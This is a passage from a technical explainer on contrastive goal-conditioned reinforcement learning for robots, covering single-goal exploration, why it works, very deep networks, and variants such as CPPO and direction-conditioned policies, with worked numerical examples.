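Many such recordings now exist. *BridgeData V2* (2023), for example, provides 50,365 demonstrations of 13 skills in 24 environments and uses them to evaluate six learning methods, including goal-conditioned RL. Engineers who use these recordings don't have to write rewards, but people still had to choose which skills and scenes to record, and that choice limits what a critic can learn. It can learn how to move a can, for instance, only if some recording shows a can moving.

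The earlier contrastive method didn't scale well to this setting. Working in simulation, the team found five design decisions that together doubled the success rate:

- The image encoder is small, with three convolutional layers (which detect local patterns) followed by a four-layer network.
- The batches are large, so each true future competes with many random ones.
- Layer normalisation keeps the signals inside the network on a common scale.
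- Data augmentation adds randomly altered copies of the training images.
- "Cold initialisation" starts the final layers with weights very close to zero, so all scores are nearly equal at first.

The preference for a small image network contrasts with the box-moving grid, where large critics helped. Agents there could collect 500 million transitions, whereas a network trained on a fixed set of images can overfit, memorising its examples instead of learning what they have in common. In their slides, Zheng and colleagues list overfitting by large vision networks as an open problem.

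Several of the simulated tasks had more than one stage. In one, the arm had to take an object out of a drawer, put it in a tray and close the drawer. The new method completed multi-stage tasks on which the alternatives finished only one stage or failed. But the project page also shows a failure on a task where the arm had to push a block across the table and then close the drawer. The arm tried to push the block and failed to close the drawer.

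The physical tests used a WidowX arm to compare the contrastive method with goal-conditioned cloning and a goal-conditioned version of IQL, the offline TD method from the AntMaze comparison. All three methods could reach for a toy eggplant on the table. Only the contrastive method could put a spoon to the left of a pot or push a can to the wall, succeeding in six of ten attempts at each. This is good evidence that the method can do these tasks, but its reliability remains uncertain because six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 30 to 80 per cent.

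### What a goal image specifies by accident

Someone who specifies a goal with a photograph of a can against a wall wants the can to be there, but the photograph also shows the arm, the table, the lighting and every other object in view. When the agent receives exact positions, the designer can use a goal map to keep the can's coordinates and drop the rest. The designer can't do this with a raw image, so the whole image becomes the goal.

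The optimal critic makes this explicit. If an image consists of an arm pose and an arrangement of everything else, the rules of probability split its score into two parts:

f* = log [ p(rest | s, a) / p(rest) ] + log [ p(arm | rest, s, a) / p(arm | rest) ]

The second part depends on the arm's pose once everything else is in place. An agent that pushes the can to the wall and then withdraws its arm has done what the person wanted, but it scores lower than an agent that holds the arm exactly as in the photograph.

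In practice, the opposite error is more troublesome. Zheng and colleagues discuss an "arm matching" problem, in which a policy copies the arm's pose from the goal image and leaves the object where it was. A perfect critic wouldn't reward this, because the whole image still doesn't match. But a learned critic has to score partial matches, and the training task can make it rely on the arm. The arm moves in nearly every recording, while most objects stay still most of the time, so the arm's pose is often enough to tell a true future from a random image of the same scene.

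When the recordings come from many rooms, the background is an even easier cue. A random image usually shows a different room, so the critic can reject it without learning how actions affect what happens. Within one room, the background stays the same whatever the robot does, so it can't help the robot choose an action. Larger batches may help partly because they contain more random images from the same room, which the critic can't reject by their background.

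A new background at test time causes a different problem, because the images no longer resemble the ones the policy learned from. The 2022 policy failed completely when the table changed from white to yellow, even though the task was the same. The same mismatch can occur if someone takes the goal photograph from another angle or leaves a cup on the table. No robot action would then reproduce the image exactly, and the theory no longer determines which action should score highest.

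An image can also omit something the task requires. In one of the drawer tasks, the handle the policy had to move was hidden from the camera. The theory assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, but a single camera image often leaves some of that out.

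## Exploring with one hard goal and no reward signal

A critic learns only from its recordings, and an agent that collects its own data has to produce them. In the 2022 experiments on contrastive RL, the designer helped by supplying training goals of varying difficulty, so the agent could reach the easy ones early and build on them. In *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2025), the agent instead pursues the same distant goal in every episode. It receives no reward, even when it reaches the goal.

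Only the data collection differs from ordinary contrastive RL. The critic still trains with InfoNCE and the LogSumExp penalty, and the actor trains to reach many states from the buffer, not only the hard goal.

The user has less to specify with this method. Liu and colleagues describe a chemist who wants one particular molecule and would otherwise have to list several easier ones for the agent to practise on.

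### Why it looks impossible

Liu and colleagues had two reasons to expect poor results. First, the critic's optimal score for a goal g is log p(g | s, a) − log p(g), and until the agent reaches g, both probabilities are zero in its data, so the formula is undefined. During that time, g never appears among the true future states or the random ones, so no term of the loss includes it. The network still produces a score for g, but this score depends on the initial weights and on how the network generalises from other states. Second, the actor trains on goals from the buffer, which doesn't yet contain g.

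The second reason is that the algorithm doesn't reward the agent for trying anything new. Many exploration methods add a bonus for visiting rare states, and others give the agent increasingly hard goals. Either approach ought to work better than repeatedly giving the agent a goal it has never reached.

### First successes

Three of the four test tasks used a simulated Sawyer robot arm, which had to put a lid on a box, move a block from one bin to another, or insert a peg into a hole. In the fourth, a point agent had to navigate a spiral maze. An episode counted as a success if the agent came close enough to the goal at any moment, but contrastive RL never received this success signal.

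To measure the difficulty, Liu and colleagues ran an agent that chose its actions at random. It never succeeded in 75 million steps on each arm task or in 40 million steps in the maze. The single-goal agent first succeeded after a few thousand episodes, averaged over five random seeds:

| Task | Random episodes, all failures | Episodes until the first success |
|---|---|---|
| Lid on box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
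| Block between bins | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Peg in hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

Since there were no successes in 600,000 episodes, the true success rate is very probably below 1 in 200,000. At that rate, an agent would need 200,000 episodes on average to succeed once. The single-goal agent was at least 12 times faster on the peg task and 60 times faster on the box task, so something other than luck must have guided it towards the goal.

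Liu and colleagues then compared the single-goal agent with one that drew its goal for each episode from a set of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by a person. They scored both agents on the hard goal alone, and the single-goal agent had a considerably higher success rate on all four tasks. This may be partly because it spent every episode pursuing the hard goal. When the team chose a single goal close to the start of the spiral maze, the two agents did about equally well. The single-goal agent could also reach many of the easier goals, especially on the box and peg tasks, although it had never pursued them while collecting data.

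The other alternatives also pursued only the hard goal, but with different learning algorithms. One, RIS, trains a second policy to propose subgoals halfway to the goal. The rest used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, with one of three kinds of feedback: a reward of 1 near the goal, the same reward with hindsight relabelling, or a dense reward that also reflects partial progress. Apart from RIS in the spiral maze, these methods rarely reached the goal.

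The failure with dense rewards is surprising, but it doesn't show that such rewards can't work. In the maze, the reward was based on distance to the goal, which can penalise the detours that a spiral requires. The arm tasks used the benchmark's own reward function, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier methods had solved these tasks with dense rewards. SAC's reward rose during training, so the agent was learning, but not enough to complete the tasks. Liu and colleagues claim only that their method outperformed every exploration strategy they tried.

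### Skills that appeared before success

Liu and colleagues saved copies of the policy throughout training and watched what each copy did. On all three arm tasks, the agent first learned to move its hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up and direct it. Most of these skills appeared before the first success. Each skill made the next one possible, since an arm can't push a block before it can reach it.

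Some of the agent's behaviour had no obvious connection to the goal, such as punching the lid until it flipped over, knocking the peg against the box and pushing the block far from the target. Later it learned to recover from mistakes, for instance by reaching down to grasp a peg it had dropped. When the team moved the object by up to 5 cm along each axis, at the start or in the middle of an episode, the single-goal agent did better than the agent with human-chosen goals in three of four tests.

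The researchers inferred the order of the skills by watching policies, which leaves room for interpretation, but two measurements support it. On the box task, the critic's representation of the state was more sensitive to the lid's position on the table early in training and to its height later. The number of distinct positions the object had visited also grew quickly at first and levelled off once the agent succeeded reliably, although no schedule was set to reduce exploration.

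Different random seeds also led to different solutions. On the bin task, one agent pushed the block against the wall and flicked it into the other bin. Another lifted the block and dropped it gently, and a third chose between the two methods depending on where the block started.

### What the ablations rule out

The benefit of exploring with one hard goal comes mainly from the data that the agent collects while pursuing it, and the actor still needs practice on other goals to make good use of that data. Liu and colleagues tested whether the agent succeeds because it specialises in one goal. If so, training the actor on the hard goal alone should help, but on the bin task it made performance worse. When they instead collected data with many goals, training the actor on the hard goal alone helped only slightly.

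Liu and colleagues also replaced the usual inner product of separate encodings, φ(s, a) · ψ(g), with one network that takes the state, action and goal together. With this critic, the single-goal agent did worse than the agent with human-chosen goals. This suggests that the separate encodings help drive exploration, although memory limits meant the test used batches of 32 instead of 256, which may have affected the results. The researchers said they had no theory of how the encodings help.

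### An implicit reward for resembling the goal

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, proposed an explanation based on the similarity ψ(s) · ψ(g) between a state's encoding and the goal's. They scale all encodings to length 1, so this similarity lies between −1 and 1. It can be high for a state far from the goal, because it reflects only what the network has learned so far.

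Their argument rests on an alignment assumption. Once the critic has trained on its data, the encoding of a state and action should equal the average encoding of the states that follow:

φ(s, a) = E[ ψ(s_f) ], with s_f drawn from the occupancy p(s_f | s, a)

Suppose an action leads to state A half the time and to state B the other half. Then φ(s, a) lies halfway between ψ(A) and ψ(B). If A's similarity to the goal is 0.8 and B's is 0.2, the critic scores the action 0.5.

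The general result follows by substituting the assumption into the critic's score and writing out the occupancy:

φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = E[ ψ(s_f) · ψ(g) ] = (1 − γ) Σ γ^(Δ−1) E[ ψ(s_{t+Δ}) · ψ(g) ], with the sum over Δ = 1, 2, 3, …

The right-hand side is 1 − γ times a Q-function whose reward at each state is that state's similarity to the goal. An actor that maximises the critic's score therefore maximises this implicit reward. Bastankhah and colleagues start the sum at the present state and leave out the factor 1 − γ, but neither difference affects which action is best. Whether this implicit reward undermines the claim that the method needs no reward is a separate question.

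The theorem partly explains how the agent can act on a goal it has no data about. Before the first success, the score can't be a sensible estimate of the chance of reaching g, but it is still a discounted average of similarities, and the agent can use it to choose actions. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and one action keeps the agent in a corridor where every state has a similarity of 0.1. That action's score is 0.1. Another action takes the agent through five more corridor states and then into a room where every state has a similarity of 0.8. The first five steps have a total weight of 0.41 and the later ones 0.59, so the score is 0.41 × 0.1 + 0.59 × 0.8, or about 0.51. The agent therefore chooses the second action, whether or not the goal is in the room.

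Taken literally, the alignment assumption requires every future state to have the same encoding, because the average of several vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that this happens if the recorded trajectories share no states and the encodings start out random. They also consider encodings spread evenly over the sphere, where the average future encoding is only proportional to φ(s, a). With 64 dimensions the factor is about 0.016, but it is the same for every action, so it doesn't change how the actions rank. Both cases describe a critic that has finished training on its data, whereas an exploring agent keeps adding new data.

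The theorem also describes an actor that maximises its score for g itself. Before the first success, Liu and colleagues' actor trains on other goals and has to generalise to g. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why training on other goals worked better than training on g alone.

The critic predicts the future of the average policy in the buffer. Commanding a single goal makes this less misleading, because all the data then comes from attempts at that goal and the average covers only older and newer versions of one policy.

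### How training rules out explored states

An agent that always moved towards high similarity would get stuck if the similarities never changed. Bastankhah and colleagues argue that training lowers the similarity wherever the agent has been without finding the goal.

In a newly initialised network, all states have nearly the same encoding, so they are all encoded close to the goal. Each encoding consists of a large shared part that points towards ψ(g) and a small part that distinguishes the state from others. The contrastive loss trains the critic to tell future states apart. The shared part does not help with this, so the updates strengthen the distinguishing part and leave the shared part unchanged. Rescaling the encoding to length 1 then shrinks both parts.

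For example, an encoding with a shared part of 0.9 has a distinguishing part of about 0.44, because the squares must add up to 1. If an update increases the distinguishing part to 0.6, the length becomes 1.08. Rescaling the encoding to length 1 then reduces the shared part to 0.83, so the encoding is less similar to the goal's. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that under repeated updates the shared part falls to zero, which leaves the encodings of visited states at right angles to the goal's. The agent then stops seeking these states and moves on to states whose encodings still resemble the goal's.

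Once the agent reaches the goal, g becomes a true future state for every state on the successful path. Training pulls these states' encodings towards ψ(g), which creates a trail of high similarity from the start to the goal. The agent follows this trail in later episodes and explores less. The team observed such trails in its experiments but has not proved that they always form.

The proof for failed paths assumes that the encodings start out symmetrically around the shared part, batches are large, learning steps are small, and ψ(g) stays fixed. Bastankhah and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry breaks down as soon as the agent enters a new room. Training on other states can also change ψ(g), though they consider a fixed ψ(g) realistic when the goal is far away and the network is flexible enough.

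In the proof, the shared part shrinks only because each update ends by rescaling the encodings to length 1. Liu and colleagues didn't rescale their encodings, so the proof doesn't directly cover the algorithm behind the robot-arm results. Their LogSumExp penalty may have a similar effect, because it discourages high scores for all pairs at once, but the proof doesn't include it.

### Tests without a neural network

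If the explanation is right, exploration shouldn't depend on a neural network. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of discs between three positions without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. They stored a list of 16 numbers for each arrangement of the discs and updated these lists with the contrastive loss. They gave the agent the rules of the puzzle, so it knew which arrangement each move would produce.

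The agent still explored effectively and solved the puzzle. Before its first success, the arrangements it had visited most often became the least similar to the goal, but afterwards this correlation reversed. The main results are for three discs, which have only 27 possible arrangements, but the same pattern appeared with four and five discs.

The team then replaced the lists with a lookup table that has a separate similarity for every pair of states. The agent needed about 100 times more samples and ended with a low success rate, probably because training changes only the table entries for states in the batch. The entries for the goal keep their initial values until the agent has visited it. Until then the original objection applies, because the agent has no data about the goal and no basis for choosing an action. When each state has one list of numbers instead, learning to tell two visited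 states apart also changes how similar both are to a goal that the agent has never seen.

Bastankhah and colleagues attribute the exploration to "low-rank" representations, meaning that a short list of numbers for each state replaces the full table of pairs. The comparison shows that shared lists work far better than separate entries, but it doesn't show how short the lists must be. With 27 states, 16 numbers per state is not a drastic compression. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), which applies contrastive RL to several agents with a common goal, similarly suggests that agents can explore towards a goal no agent has reached if their compressed representations capture general relationships between actions and goals.

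### Changing what looks like the goal

The remaining experiments used small mazes, including one with four connected rooms. In a version without a neural network, the team gave the agent an imaginary goal, a random vector that matched no state in the maze. At first, all states were similar to this vector. As the agent moved from room to room, the similarity fell, first in the rooms it had visited earliest. The agent eventually covered the whole maze, and it wandered at random once the similarity was about zero for every state.

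Liu and colleagues had earlier seen a less encouraging result when they gave an agent an unreachable goal in a maze. The agent, which did use neural networks, seemed to head for the goal, got stuck and left a fair number of states unexplored. This may be because the goal was a place in the maze rather than a random vector, so the network could keep representing nearby states as similar to it. Neither paper tests this explanation, but the two results suggest that an impossible goal isn't a reliable way to make an agent explore everything.

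Two further tests changed the similarities directly in the version with neural networks, which is stronger evidence than watching them change during training. In the first, the team gave a patch of floor in the top-right room the same encoding as the goal. The agent visited that room much more often than without the change. Even when it reached the true goal, it often detoured through the patch. In a related test without a planted patch, the team placed a partly trained agent near the goal. It went to the closest area with high similarity, although a shorter path led directly to the goal.

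In the second test, the team gave every state in one room the opposite of the goal's encoding, so that its similarity to the goal was −1. The agent avoided that room both during and after training and found another way to the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues suggest that designers could use this to keep agents out of dangerous areas. Designers would have to know in advance which states are dangerous, and the test covers only a simple maze with another route. For the robot arm, the team only observed that the hand moved towards areas of high similarity and that the similarity of those areas then fell.

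The mazes also help explain why human-chosen goals did worse. When the team drew a new random goal for each episode, the agent kept returning to areas that a single-goal agent would have ruled out. The similarity of visited states never fell to zero everywhere, and the agent often got trapped in small regions where the similarity stayed slightly higher. In another test, the critic learned from data that another agent had collected. It learned to reach the goal consistently if that agent also used single-goal exploration, but only sometimes if the data came from one of two classical exploration algorithms.

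### How much exploration the method needs

One of those two algorithms, R-MAX, assumes that every unvisited state gives the highest possible reward until experience corrects it. Single-goal exploration similarly starts by treating every state as a possible goal. R-MAX has a proven limit on how much experience it needs, but Bastankhah and colleagues have no such guarantee for the single-goal method. They leave open whether the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the environment, even in a finite environment. In the worst case, the agent would have to search every state before finding the goal.

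A neural network may avoid such a search by ruling out states close to those the agent has visited. The team tested this in the four-room maze by adding a coordinate that changed at random whenever the agent was in one particular room. For comparison, it used an agent that received a reward at the goal and a bonus for states that seemed new. The random coordinate always produces new states, so such a bonus can keep an agent in that room indefinitely. A second test added a coordinate that the agent could control but didn't need. The numbers are the shares of all grid cells that each agent visited in 300,000 steps:

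| Maze | Single-goal agent | Agent with novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Random coordinate in one room | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Unneeded coordinate | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The single-goal agent explored the original maze thoroughly but explored the irrelevant states less. It also reached the goal slightly more often in the original maze (98 per cent of episodes against 90 per cent). These results suggest that the method can avoid an exhaustive search in practice, though visiting 40 per cent of all cells is still a lot when the task never required one of the coordinates.

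### Who chooses the training goals

With single-goal exploration, the user still has to describe one complete target state, such as the positions of the hand and the peg when the peg is in the hole. This is less work than designing a series of goals, but it doesn't help when the user wants an agent that can reach many goals and doesn't yet know which ones. The agent then needs a way to choose its own goals.

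*Walk the Random Walk* (2022) describes the difficulty of choosing training goals, which must be varied enough to teach different behaviours but not so hard that the agent learns nothing. Its agent keeps a memory of goals and takes random steps to find new ones. It also trains a separate network to predict whether the agent can get from one state to another. This network helps the agent choose goals and supplies the reward for reaching them.

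In *Unsupervised Contrastive Goal Reaching* (2025), the agent proposes its own training goals and judges which are reachable using the critic that contrastive RL already trains, so it needs no extra network. Earlier methods often needed a model of which goals the agent had covered or a network that generated new ones, and both become hard to train when a goal has many coordinates. The method outperformed strong earlier ones on a variety of tasks, particularly those with complex, high-dimensional goals.

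An agent can also choose intermediate goals on the way to a final goal set by a person. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, the encodings are points on a sphere, and the agent places waypoints along the arc from its current state to the goal. In the simplest case, if the state and goal are 90 degrees apart, two waypoints would lie at 30 and 60 degrees. The full method also applies a learned rotation, because getting from A to B can be harder than getting back.

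The agent uses the same encodings to decide how many waypoints it needs, so it can plan more stages for a tower than for a single cube. It learned to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards or demonstrations. On the eight-cube task, strong exploration methods never reached the goal in a billion steps. The method performed substantially worse with a fixed number of waypoints. According to the paper, it is unclear whether contrastive RL could solve much longer tasks with only its own exploration and larger networks.

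## Very deep networks trained only to reach goals

Testing larger networks takes many training runs with tens of millions of steps each. The original contrastive RL code was slow because it simulated the robot on ordinary processors and then had to send the data to a graphics processor (GPU) for training. In 2024, Bortkiewicz and colleagues released JaxGCRL, a codebase and set of benchmark tasks that keeps the simulator, replay buffer and training on one GPU. With 1,024 copies of the environment running in parallel, it completes 10 million steps in about ten minutes, up to 22 times faster than before.

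JaxGCRL's designers still had to specify the goals and success threshold of each task. For example:

| Task | Coordinates that count as the goal | Where the goals come from | Success threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | tip of a two-part arm | a disc of radius 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Pusher Easy | the object the arm pushes | a 0.3 × 0.4 rectangle | 0.1 |
| Ant | the robot | a circle of radius 10 | 0.5 |
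| Ant Maze | the robot | a list of places in the maze | 0.5 |
| Ant Soccer | the ball | a circle of radius 5 | 0.5 |
| Humanoid | the robot, including its height | a disc, 1 to 5 metres away | 0.5 |

Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, and the discount factor is 0.99. As in the earlier experiments, the threshold is used only to score the contrastive agent. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent comes within the threshold of the goal at least once, and the "time near goal" is the number of steps it spends there.

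The benchmark's standard critic also differs from the one in the 2022 paper. It uses the negative of the distance between the two encodings, −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖, instead of their inner product, so the best possible score is 0. In early tests, this version kept agents near the goal for much longer than the alternatives. Wider and deeper networks generally did better, but at a width of 1,024 units extra depth stopped helping. Layer normalisation let the largest network keep improving.

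### From 4 layers to 1,024

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, took depth much further. Networks for robot control usually have two to five layers, while large language models can have more than a hundred. The team built the actor and both encoders from identical blocks, each of which repeats three operations four times:

1. A dense layer computes weighted sums of its inputs.
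2. Layer normalisation brings the results to a common scale.
3. The Swish function replaces each number x with x · σ(x), which is close to x for large positive numbers and close to 0 for large negative ones.

The block then adds its original input to the result:

h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(h_i)

Here h_i is the input to block i and F_i is everything the block computes. This addition, called a residual connection, makes deep networks trainable. During training, a correction travels from the output back to the first layer. If each of 64 plain layers shrank it by 10 per cent, only about 0.1 per cent of it would reach that layer. With residual connections, the correction can also travel along the additions, which don't shrink it.

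The next table shows the average time near the goal, in steps out of 1,000, for networks with 4 and 64 dense layers:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 | 2.5× |
| Arm Push Hard | 171 | 410 | 2.4× |
| Arm Binpick Hard | 38 | 219 | 5.7× |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8× |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3× |
| Ant U4-Maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25× |
| Ant U5-Maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63× |
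| Humanoid | 12.6 | 649 | 52× |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50× |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051× |

The paper summarises these gains as 2 to 50 times, but the multiples can mislead because they are largest where the shallow network scored almost nothing. The thousandfold gain in Humanoid Big Maze amounts to 59 steps, while the 2.5-fold gain in Arm Push Easy amounts to 454 steps. The score also combines how quickly the robot reaches the goal, how often it gets there and how long it stays. A score of 59 could come from a robot that stays at the goal for 590 steps in one episode out of ten, or from one that briefly passes the goal in every episode.

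Performance often jumped at a particular depth (8 layers in Ant Big Maze and 64 in Humanoid U-Maze). The jumps came with new behaviour. A humanoid with a 4-layer network fell over or threw itself towards the goal, while one with 16 layers walked there upright. In the U-shaped maze, a humanoid with 64 layers struggled at the wall and collapsed, but one with 256 layers folded forward and vaulted over it. Another sat on the wall and wriggled across. The goal specifies only a position, so going over the wall counts as much as walking around it.

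Scores in Humanoid U-Maze kept rising with depth up to 1,024 layers, the most the team had the resources to train. In that largest setup, the critic's encoders had 1,024 layers but the actor had only 512, because a 1,024-layer actor's loss exploded at the start of training.

Adding depth also improved performance with fewer extra weights than adding width. Networks with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed 4-layer networks with up to 2,048 units per layer in all three environments tested. The number of weights in a dense layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so doubling a network's width about quadruples its weights, while doubling its depth about doubles them. The paper states this relationship backwards. Larger training batches helped the deeper networks but barely affected the 4-layer ones.

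### Where depth didn't help, and what it cost

Wang and colleagues also used deeper networks in SAC, with and without hindsight relabelling, and in TD3 with relabelling. None improved beyond 4 layers, and some got worse. Goal-conditioned cloning improved on one arm task but had no meaningful success on the humanoid or in Ant Big Maze.

SAC received a reward of 1 for every step within the threshold. Apart from discounting, it therefore trained directly on the score that the researchers used to compare the methods. The 64-layer contrastive agent still beat every alternative on eight of the ten tasks. The exceptions were two humanoid mazes, where SAC learned faster and the contrastive agent never clearly overtook it.

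Adding layers helped little when contrastive RL learned from fixed recordings. Going from 4 to 64 layers drastically reduced performance in two of three environments from the OGBench benchmark and slightly improved it in the third. Keeping the actor shallow didn't solve the problem, and neither did the near-zero starting weights that had helped with robot images.

Training time grew with depth. A run in Humanoid U-Maze took 3.2 hours with 4 layers, 17 hours with 64 and 134 hours with 1,024. (Another table in the paper gives running times 2.7 times as long for the same task, perhaps because those runs had more steps.) Even so, on seven of the ten tasks the 64-layer agent passed SAC's final score in less time than SAC needed for its whole run. But on the plain humanoid task, it took 6.4 hours to pass the score SAC reached in half an hour.

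### Does the loss explain the gains?

Wang and colleagues suggest that contrastive RL may tolerate depth because its critic learns by classification. They take the idea from Farebrother and colleagues, who trained value networks by classification instead of regression (predicting a number). The critics in SAC and TD3 use regression with TD targets, which change whenever the network does. For a contrastive critic, the recorded trajectory determines which candidate state is correct, so the answer doesn't change as the network trains.

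The two losses also produce corrections of different sizes. With squared error, the correction is twice the gap between estimate and target. At γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, values can be as high as 100, and an estimate of 60 with a target of 80 gives a correction of 40. With InfoNCE, the correction to a candidate's score is the probability the critic assigned to that candidate, minus 1 if it was the right one. It always lies between −1 and 1, which plausibly makes a deep network easier to train.

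SAC and TD3 did not benefit from depth, which fits this explanation. But these methods differ from contrastive RL in more than the loss, so the result doesn't show that the loss is the cause. A clean test would change only the loss, for example by training a deep critic to regress on recorded outcomes. In the box-moving grid described earlier, a deep Q-network that learned from recorded outcomes was among the methods that gained most from a larger critic. Fixed targets may therefore matter more than classification. The gain for goal-conditioned cloning also suggests this, because cloning has fixed targets but no contrastive critic.

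Other results show that the loss can't be the whole explanation. Removing layer normalisation made performance much worse, and so did replacing Swish with the more common ReLU function, which sets every negative number to zero. The actor doesn't learn by classification, yet in Ant Big Maze deepening the actor helped more than deepening the critic. Training on the fixed recordings gave poor results even with the same contrastive loss.

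A further experiment separated the effect of depth on learning from its effect on exploration. One network, the collector, acted in the environment and filled a shared replay buffer. A deep and a shallow learner trained only on that buffer. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments when the collector was deep, but both did about equally badly when the collector had 4 layers. Depth therefore helps an agent gather better data and learn more from it, and the second benefit depends on the first.

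This makes the offline failure more puzzling, because the deep learner also trained on data it hadn't collected. However, its buffer kept receiving new data from an improving agent. That may be the important difference, but Wang and colleagues leave the question open.

The extra layers seem to help the critic learn the maze's layout. In Ant U4-Maze, where the robot must first move away from the goal, a 4-layer critic gave high scores to places close to the goal in a straight line, even behind a wall, while a 64-layer critic's scores followed the corridor. In a simpler maze, the team trained agents only on goals at most 3 units from the start and tested them on goals further away. With 4 layers, the robot reached only the nearest test goal, 4 units away, but with 64 it sometimes reached the furthest.

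### Learning only from the current policy

*Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2026) kept the contrastive critic but changed how the actor learns from it. The method, CPPO, is on-policy, meaning that it collects a batch of experience with the current policy, trains on it and then discards it instead of keeping a replay buffer. The critic's positive examples therefore no longer come from outdated policies.

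The actor learns through PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how much the policy can change at once. PPO uses each action's "advantage", which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. CPPO calculates this from the critic's scores. Suppose two actions score −2 and −3 and the policy picks each half the time. The average is −2.5, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, and PPO makes the first action more likely. With the usual limit of 0.2, raising that action's probability above 0.6, or 1.2 times its old value, does not improve PPO's objective any further.

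Osman and colleagues tested CPPO on 18 simulated tasks with ten seeds each. It beat earlier contrastive methods on 14 tasks and matched or beat PPO with hand-written dense rewards on 12. It did best on tasks with few possible actions, such as grid worlds and simplified battles from the video game StarCraft. On three JaxGCRL tasks with continuous actions, CPPO's normalised score was 0.81, against 0.92 for the older contrastive method. The researchers suspect CPPO scored lower because it can't list every possible action in these tasks and has to estimate the average score from a few sampled ones, but they haven't tested this.

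A result in Connector is relevant to the classification explanation. In this task, several agents must draw paths across a grid without crossing one another. CPPO and PPO did about equally well with 3 agents, but with 23 agents CPPO won 10.7 per cent of episodes and PPO won 0.6 per cent. Osman and colleagues suggest that PPO's critic regresses on returns that are nearly all close to zero, while a contrastive critic only has to distinguish better attempts from worse ones. But the two methods also received different information. PPO received a bonus for connecting and a small penalty for each step before that, while CPPO's goal was zero distance between each agent and its target.

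CPPO often moves the designer's work from the reward to the goal map. In 12 of the 18 tasks, the goal is a number that measures progress, such as the enemy team's total health or the distance to a target. CPPO doesn't add this number up as a reward, but the designers still had to decide how to measure progress. In a task with a locked door, for example, they combined the distance from the key to the door with the distance from the player to the goal, which builds in the knowledge that the key matters.

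Osman and colleagues argue that such goals are easier to design than rewards. They tried seven goals and seven rewards across two tasks, and performance varied far more between rewards than between goals. How far this generalises depends on the variants they chose, though the goals included some coarse ones, such as the fraction of agents already connected.

### Telling the actor which way to go

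A shallow network may also fail because of how the actor receives its goal. In contrastive RL, the critic learns an encoding of the goal, but the actor gets the goal's raw coordinates, and the straight line to them may pass through a wall. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, instead give the actor a direction and a distance in the critic's encoding space. The real encodings have 64 numbers, but suppose they had two, with the robot's position encoded as (1, 1) and the goal as (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), so the actor receives the distance 5 and the direction (0.6, 0.8), along with the full state.

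Early in training, the encoding of a distant goal is unreliable because the agent has never been near it, so the agent heads for waypoints while collecting data. Every 25 steps, it draws 32 recently visited states and picks as its waypoint the one whose encoding has the largest inner product with the goal's encoding. After training, it heads directly for the final goal.

Swaminathan and colleagues compared this method with ordinary contrastive RL on nine simulated tasks, using networks with only two hidden layers. The method had a higher average success rate on seven tasks, though the 95 per cent confidence intervals are clearly separate on only three of them. The largest gain was on Pusher Easy, where the success rate rose from 4 to 55 per cent. Enlarging the ordinary actor to the same number of weights raised its success rate there to only 5 per cent, so the gain came from the new input.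 On Ant Soccer, the method reduced the success rate from 23 to 13 per cent.

The actor relies on the direction. When the researchers reversed it for a wheeled robot in a maze, success fell from 46 to 0.2 per cent. Changing the input can therefore achieve some of what Wang and colleagues achieved with depth. But in Humanoid U-Maze, the hardest task the two studies share, the robot reached the goal in only 8 per cent of episodes and spent an average of 4 steps at the goal. Swaminathan and colleagues leave combining the direction input with deeper networks to future work.

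The waypoints also helped the robot keep the object at the goal. On Pusher Hard, the full method moved the object to the goal in fewer episodes than a version without waypoints (48 per cent against 69 per cent), but then kept it within the threshold for more of the remaining steps (66 per cent against 39 per cent). Swaminathan and colleagues attribute this to the agent keeping each waypoint for 25 steps. An agent that arrives early spends the rest of that time at its target, so its training data contain many examples of staying there.

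## Arriving at a goal versus staying there

The choice of objective determines whether the agent with waypoints or the one without did better on Pusher Hard. Contrastive RL maximises occupancy, which counts every step at the goal. Other methods, starting with Kaelbling's table of expected steps, minimise the hitting time, the number of steps until the agent first arrives.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can follow one of two paths. The first reaches the goal at step 3 and never returns, so its occupancy is 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081. The second reaches the goal at step 10 and stays there, so its occupancy is 0.9⁹, or about 0.387. An agent that maximises occupancy takes the second path, while one that minimises hitting time takes the first. The first path would have the higher occupancy only if the agent stayed at the goal for at least seven steps.

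The conflict disappears if the agent always stays once it arrives. Its occupancy is then the average of γ^(N−1), where N is the step of arrival. Akella (2023), in *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, derives a bound that links this to the expected hitting time:

log E[γ^(N−1)] ≥ −E[N − 1] × log(1/γ)

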